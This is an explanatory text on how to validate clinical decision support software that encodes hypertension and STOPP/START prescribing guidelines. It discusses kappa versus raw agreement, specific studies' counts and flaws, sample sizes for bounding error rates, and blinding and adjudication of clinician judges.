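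### The Korean LIGHT system

*Verification & Validation of the Knowledge Base for the Hypertension Management CDSS* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2010) describes two tests of LIGHT, a Korean system with 256 rules from JNC7, the US hypertension guideline of the time. The test cases came from 201 hospital patients. In the first test, the research team worked out the expected recommendations from the encoded rules and compared them with the software's output, which matched exactly in every case.

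Two physicians who hadn't helped build the system then received an explanation of JNC7 and a document listing all 256 rules. For each patient, they chose whether to add, maintain, increase or remove drugs in six classes. A more experienced physician reviewed the cases where their choices differed from LIGHT's. The review showed that nobody had encoded one of the document's rules, which linked one type of calcium channel blocker to angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries). The first test could not have found this omission, because its expected answers came from the encoded rules.

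Kim and colleagues report 85% agreement on compelling indications, which are other illnesses that call for a particular class of drug, and 100% on absolute contraindications. The counts behind these figures are very uneven:

| | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices to add, maintain or increase a drug that matched LIGHT | 137 of 161 | 149 of 175 |
| Choices to remove a drug that matched LIGHT | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

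The 100% therefore seems to rest on four decisions and to leave out the cases that matter most for safety. Kim and colleagues mention a physician's failure to recognise an absolute contraindication as one reason for disagreement. That physician kept or added the drug, so the case would not appear among the decisions to remove a drug.

The 85% has a similar limitation because it is a share of the physicians' choices. Physician A's choices matched only 140 of LIGHT's 537 recommendations, about a quarter. Many of the others were probably reasonable alternatives, since several drug classes can suit one patient and a doctor needs only one or two. But a system that recommended every class for everyone would score even higher. The study also didn't count a disagreement when LIGHT suggested a change and the physician left a well-controlled patient's drugs alone. This is fair to both sides, but it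 means the score can't show whether LIGHT suggests too much.

### Agreement by chance

Two judges who both say "treat" most of the time will often agree even if neither looks at the patient. Suppose that software and a clinician each decide whether 100 patients need a drug:

| | Clinician: treat | Clinician: don't treat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software: treat** | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| **Software: don't treat** | 7 | 5 | 12 |
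| **Total** | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The software and the clinician agree on 80 + 5 = 85 patients, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. In total, the software recommends treatment for 88% of patients and the clinician for 87%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would recommend treatment for 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of patients and neither would for 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the sum of these, 0.781.

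Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judges actually achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the 85% agreement is only seven percentage points above the 78% expected by chance, out of a possible 22. The gain is small because, as the table shows, the judges agreed on only five of the 20 patients for whom at least one of them said "don't treat".

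Software that recommended treatment for everybody would have a kappa of 0, even though it would agree with this clinician on 87 patients, two more than the software in the table.

Anchala, Di Angelantonio and colleagues (2013), in *Development and Validation of a Clinical and Computerised Decision Support System*, report the same percentage agreement with a much higher kappa. Their software applies India's 2007 hypertension guideline in primary care, and they compared its advice for 60 patients with the advice of independent government doctors. Both recommended drugs for 36 patients and neither did for 15, which gives 85% agreement. The software alone recommended them for three and the doctors alone for six. Because the software recommended drugs for 65% of patients and the doctors for 70%, chance would produce only 56% agreement, and kappa is 0.66.

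This comparison covers whether to prescribe, but not the harder question of which drug. The study also compared the blood pressure stages assigned by the software and the doctors, which matched for 54 of the 60 patients. A stage follows from the readings and the guideline's cut-offs, with no room for clinical judgement. So unless the software and the doctors used different readings, one or both misapplied the guideline for each of the other six patients, and the 90% agreement rate doesn't show which.

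Kappa gives equal weight to a missed drug and an unnecessary one, and it falls when nearly all patients need the same decision, even if the software is accurate. If only 2 of 100 patients should get an alert, and the software misses one of them and gives one false alert, agreement is 98% but kappa is 0.49. Publishing the full table of counts avoids most of these problems, because readers can see which decisions the judges disagreed about.

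### Five specialists and a lifestyle system

Readers can also use published counts to check a kappa. *Hybrid expert system for lifestyle recommendations in hypertensive patients* (Valles-Coral, Pinedo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Peruvian system that combines rules with a statistical grouping of similar patients. It gives advice on physical activity, stress, nutrition, sleep, taking medicines as prescribed, and general habits such as smoking. Two cardiologists and three clinical nutritionists judged 120 cases without seeing the system's output. Their majority view agreed with the system 78.3% of the time, and the reported overall kappa was 0.742.

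The counts don't support the kappa of 0.742. For sleep, the system rated 112 patients "urgent" and the specialists rated 109 urgent, and they agreed on 89.2% of cases. Chance agreement would be (112 × 109 + 8 × 11) / 120² = 85.4%, so kappa is about 0.26, but the published value is 0.784. For general habits, the same calculation gives about 0.24, against a published 0.634. Pooling all six areas gives about 0.47. A kappa of 0.742 would require chance agreement of 16%, but chance agreement is at least 42% in every area.

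The study also used a chi-square test, which compares totals, and found no significant difference between the system's recommendations and the specialists'. The system recommended a restricted diet to 72 of the 120 people and the specialists to 65, but these totals would be the same even if only 17 people had received that advice from both.

The specialists used their own clinical judgement, while the system's rules came from clinical thresholds, published evidence and expert consensus. The study therefore measures how closely the system's advice resembles that of specialists, and even perfect agreement would not have shown that the rules matched any particular guideline. The system also rated sleep as urgent for 99% of the full set of patients, which gives a doctor little help in deciding whom to talk to about it.

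### How often doctors agree with each other

If two clinicians applying the same criteria often disagree, software can't agree fully with both. Parodi López, Belfrage and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the inter-rater reliability of drug treatment assessments*, had two physicians independently apply STOPP/START, the checklist for older people's prescriptions, to two groups of patients:

| | Hip fracture patients | Primary care patients |
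|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 302 |
| Median age | 85 | 74 |
| Checklist version | 1 | 2 |
| Problems that at least one physician found | 782 | 955 |
| Problems that only one physician found | 500 (64%) | 614 (64%) |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |

In the primary care group, kappa dropped to 0.37 when the analysis left out the criteria on flu and pneumococcal vaccines. Those criteria probably raised kappa because they apply to so many older people and take little interpretation. The physicians disagreed partly because of how the criteria were worded and partly because they had used different sources of patient data.

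A doctor may not agree with their own earlier answers. *Inappropriate Prescriptions in Older People*, a study of the Portuguese version of the checklist, had one rater assess 334 patients' records twice, two weeks apart. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.70 for the STOPP criteria. Three other raters, who each assessed the same 205 patients, agreed almost perfectly with one another. It is odd that three people agreed more closely than one person did with themselves, possibly because the three had settled on shared interpretations beforehand. High agreement between judges can therefore come from joint training as well as from clear criteria.

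These studies imply a limit on how often even perfect software can agree with clinicians. Suppose two doctors each give the guideline's intended answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of patients, and a perfectly faithful program will agree with each of them on 90%. An 85% agreement rate with one physician, like those in the Korean and Indian studies, could therefore come from software with few errors or many.

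### The signals that hospital teams rejected in OPERAM

OPERAM, a trial in Switzerland, Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands, tested whether reviewing older patients' drugs could prevent hospital admissions. Its software ran the 110 STOPP/START algorithms that the multidisciplinary panel had agreed on. A team of a physician and a pharmacist then decided whether each signal (a suggestion to stop or start a drug) suited the patient. *Frequency and Acceptance of Clinical Decision Support System-Generated STOPP/START Signals* (Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software produced 5,080 signals for 826 patients and that the teams accepted 39.1% of the signals.

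Acceptance varied enormously between criteria. These are some of the most frequent signals:

| Signal | Times generated | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Start vitamin D in people who are housebound, have falls or have weakened bones | 99 | 75.8% |
| Stop a benzodiazepine (a type of sedative) taken for four weeks or more | 181 | 64.1% |
| Stop a drug that has no evidence-based reason | 1,412 | 54.2% |
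| Stop a blood-thinning drug in someone with a significant risk of bleeding | 75 | 4.0% |
| Start a strong opioid for moderate to severe pain | 162 | 2.5% |

Some of that 61% of signals were encoding errors, but not all. When the project turned the checklist into algorithms, it chose to risk too many signals rather than too few. It left out conditions that were hard to encode, such as the statin criterion's exception for patients at the end of life. Sallevelt and colleagues expect that these simplifications produced false signals and lowered acceptance. The opioid criterion applies only if milder painkillers have failed or would not be enough. A list of diagnoses and drugs rarely shows this, which may explain why the teams almost always rejected that criterion's signals.

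Other rejections came from how the software counted them. A patient on regular opioids without a laxative triggered both a STOPP signal about the opioid and a START signal for a laxative. The software let the team accept only one recommendation per drug, and the team usually accepted the laxative. The STOPP signal then counted as rejected, although the checklist supported it.

Acceptance also depended on which team judged the signals. After adjustment for patient differences, the Irish team accepted 27 percentage points more of the STOPP signals than the Swiss team, and 31 points more of the START signals. All four hospitals used the same algorithms, so the encoding can't explain the gap. The Irish team worked in Cork, where the checklist originated, and may have known it better. Sallevelt and colleagues think the teams' experience and turnover are a more likely explanation, because the Swiss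 team changed its physician–pharmacist pairs more often.

The acceptance rate can also depend on when a study measures it. In *Multidisciplinary medication review during older patient hospitalization according to STOPP/START criteria*, a study of 674 hospital patients, a clinical committee at first agreed to withdraw or modify 47% of the prescriptions that the ten most common STOPP criteria had flagged. By discharge, doctors had amended 67%.

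In SENATOR, another trial of the checklist, the software sent its signals straight to the attending doctors, who acted on about 15% of them. A pharmacist and a physician later judged 39% of the signals to be of possible or definite clinical importance. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people*, the article on the checklist's third version, contrasts the 15% with OPERAM, where about 62% of patients had at least one recommendation carried out. Most of the apparent difference comes from counting signals in SENATOR and patients in OPERAM. SENATOR patients had about 4.6 signals each, so if doctors had acted on each one independently with a probability of 15%, about 1 − 0.85⁴·⁶ = 53% of patients would have had at least one change.

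Teams that judge signals see only the rules that fired. Among OPERAM's 826 patients, 13 of the 110 algorithms never fired. This is unsurprising for some, such as the criterion against ticlopidine, an old antiplatelet drug. But the criterion on taking two or more anticholinergic drugs together also never fired, even though the patients took a median of ten medicines. Perhaps no patient had such a combination, or perhaps the rule's drug list was wrong. An acceptance rate can't distinguish these explanations, because there was no signal to accept or reject.

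### Good reasons to depart from a guideline

The main objection to any comparison with ordinary practice is that good clinicians don't always follow guidelines. A guideline gives advice for a type of patient, and the doctor may know something about the individual that changes the decision. *Hospital physicians' and older patients' agreement* (Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues, 2022) followed OPERAM's recommendations to the next stage, when the team discussed them with the patient and the hospital doctor. The most common reason for disagreement, at 40%, was that patients were reluctant to stop or start a drug, which is not an error in the rule. In the earlier stage, the teams' acceptance rate for STOPP signals was also about 12 percentage points lower for patients with more than nine illnesses, perhaps because one illness ruled out the treatment for another.

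On this view, a comparison with practice can give software a lower score for following the guideline and a higher score for departing from it. If GPs in one area rarely order CT scans for people aged 60 to 64 with weight loss and back pain, a pancreatic cancer rule with the minimum age mistakenly set at 65 will match their decisions better than one with the correct age of 60. A team that tuned its rules to improve the agreement would be encoding local habits and presenting them as NICE guidance.

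Clinicians' ordinary judgement also covers more than a guideline does. *Majority of drug-related problems identified during medication review* (Verdoorn, Kwint and colleagues, 2015) compared the STOPP/START checklist with the problems that Dutch community pharmacists found in full reviews of 457 older people's medicines. Most of the problems were not on the checklist, so a perfect encoding of STOPP/START would seem to miss more than it found when compared with those pharmacists.

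Still, comparing the system's advice with clinicians' decisions can reveal problems that a test of fidelity misses. If experienced teams reject 96% of the signals about blood-thinning drugs, the alert will waste doctors' time even if it follows the checklist word for word, and the checklist's developers may want to know. But a rejection alone doesn't show whether the encoder, the checklist or the patient's circumstances led to it. A team can separate these causes by asking the clinician both "would you do this for this patient?" and "does the guideline recommend this for this patient?" A "no" to the second question suggests that the encoding is wrong or the guideline is unclear, while a "no" to only the first reflects clinical judgement.

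### How many cases

Even a perfect result on a sample leaves room for error. If the software gives wrong advice to a share e of patients, the chance that n randomly drawn cases contain no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3% and 100 cases, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8%. So a team that finds no errors in 100 random cases can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%, and for larger samples the limit is roughly 3/n:

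| Random cases without an error | Error rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In a system that advises on 10,000 patients a year, a 3% error rate would mean 300 wrong recommendations. Small samples can't rule out much higher rates. For example, Physician A's three agreements with LIGHT about removing a drug are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 63%.

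The same reasoning applies when a study finds some disagreements. For the Indian system, 51 agreements among 60 patients give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 92%. Anchala and colleagues report an interval of 83.6% to 85.3%, which is far too narrow for so few patients. Their interval for kappa, 0.46 to 0.86, better reflects the uncertainty in a sample of 60.

The 3% limit holds only if the team draws the cases at random from the patients the software will be used for, and it applies to the system as a whole. A particular rule may hardly be tested. If the pancreatic rule applies to one patient in 500, a random sample of 100 cases has only an 18% chance of including even one such patient. Teams that choose their cases deliberately, as Tso and colleagues did to cover every major pathway in the later version of ATHENA-HTN, are much more likely to test the rare rules, but they can't estimate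 an error rate from the result because their cases don't represent the patients in a clinic. A team that wants to test the rare rules and estimate the error rate needs two sets of cases.

### Blinding, several judges and adjudication

A comparison with clinicians is easier to interpret if the clinicians answer before they see the software's recommendations. In the Korean study, the physicians chose first, then saw LIGHT's recommendations and could change their choices. Physician A did so in 14 cases and physician B in 8. If Kim and colleagues had collected only the final choices, agreement would probably have been higher without any change to the software. OPERAM's teams saw each signal before judging it, which suits a study of whether doctors would accept the signal but not a test of what they would have decided without it.

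Adding judges reduces the effect of individual slips. If each judge errs on 10% of cases, independently, a majority of three will be wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. As with clinicians who review rules, this works only for mistakes that the judges don't share. There can also be no majority when there are more than two possible answers. The five Peruvian specialists chose between three levels of advice in most areas, so a split of two, two and one was possible. Valles-Coral and colleagues define consensus in one place as agreement between at least three of the five, but in another they accept the view of two, which doesn't settle such a split.

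Judges may also need the option of giving no answer. Miller (2002), in *Reference Standards in Evaluating System Performance*, warns that experts can mislead when they stand in for a gold standard, a reliable independent measure of the right answer. He imagines a computer that uses its description of lupus to generate a patient with fever, joint pain, a rash and abdominal pain. An expert panel might decide that the patient has Lyme disease, although such general findings can't establish either diagnosis. Experts rarely say so when asked for a diagnosis. Guidelines that leave out some patients cause the same problem. A judge who can choose only "treat" or "don't treat" will invent advice for these patients, and software that correctly reports that the guideline has none will be marked wrong. A third option, "not covered by the guideline", prevents this.

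In adjudication, another expert examines each disagreement and decides who was right. This gives the team a list of faults to correct as well as a percentage of agreement. It works best if the adjudicator has the guideline's text and doesn't know which answer came from the software, since people may defer to a computer or distrust it. The adjudicator usually sees only the disagreements, so an error that the software and the clinician share goes unexamined. To look for shared errors, a team can give the adjudicator a random sample of the agreements, without marking which they are, and add some patients at the edges of the rules, such as a person of exactly 60, whom both sides may have misjudged in the same way.
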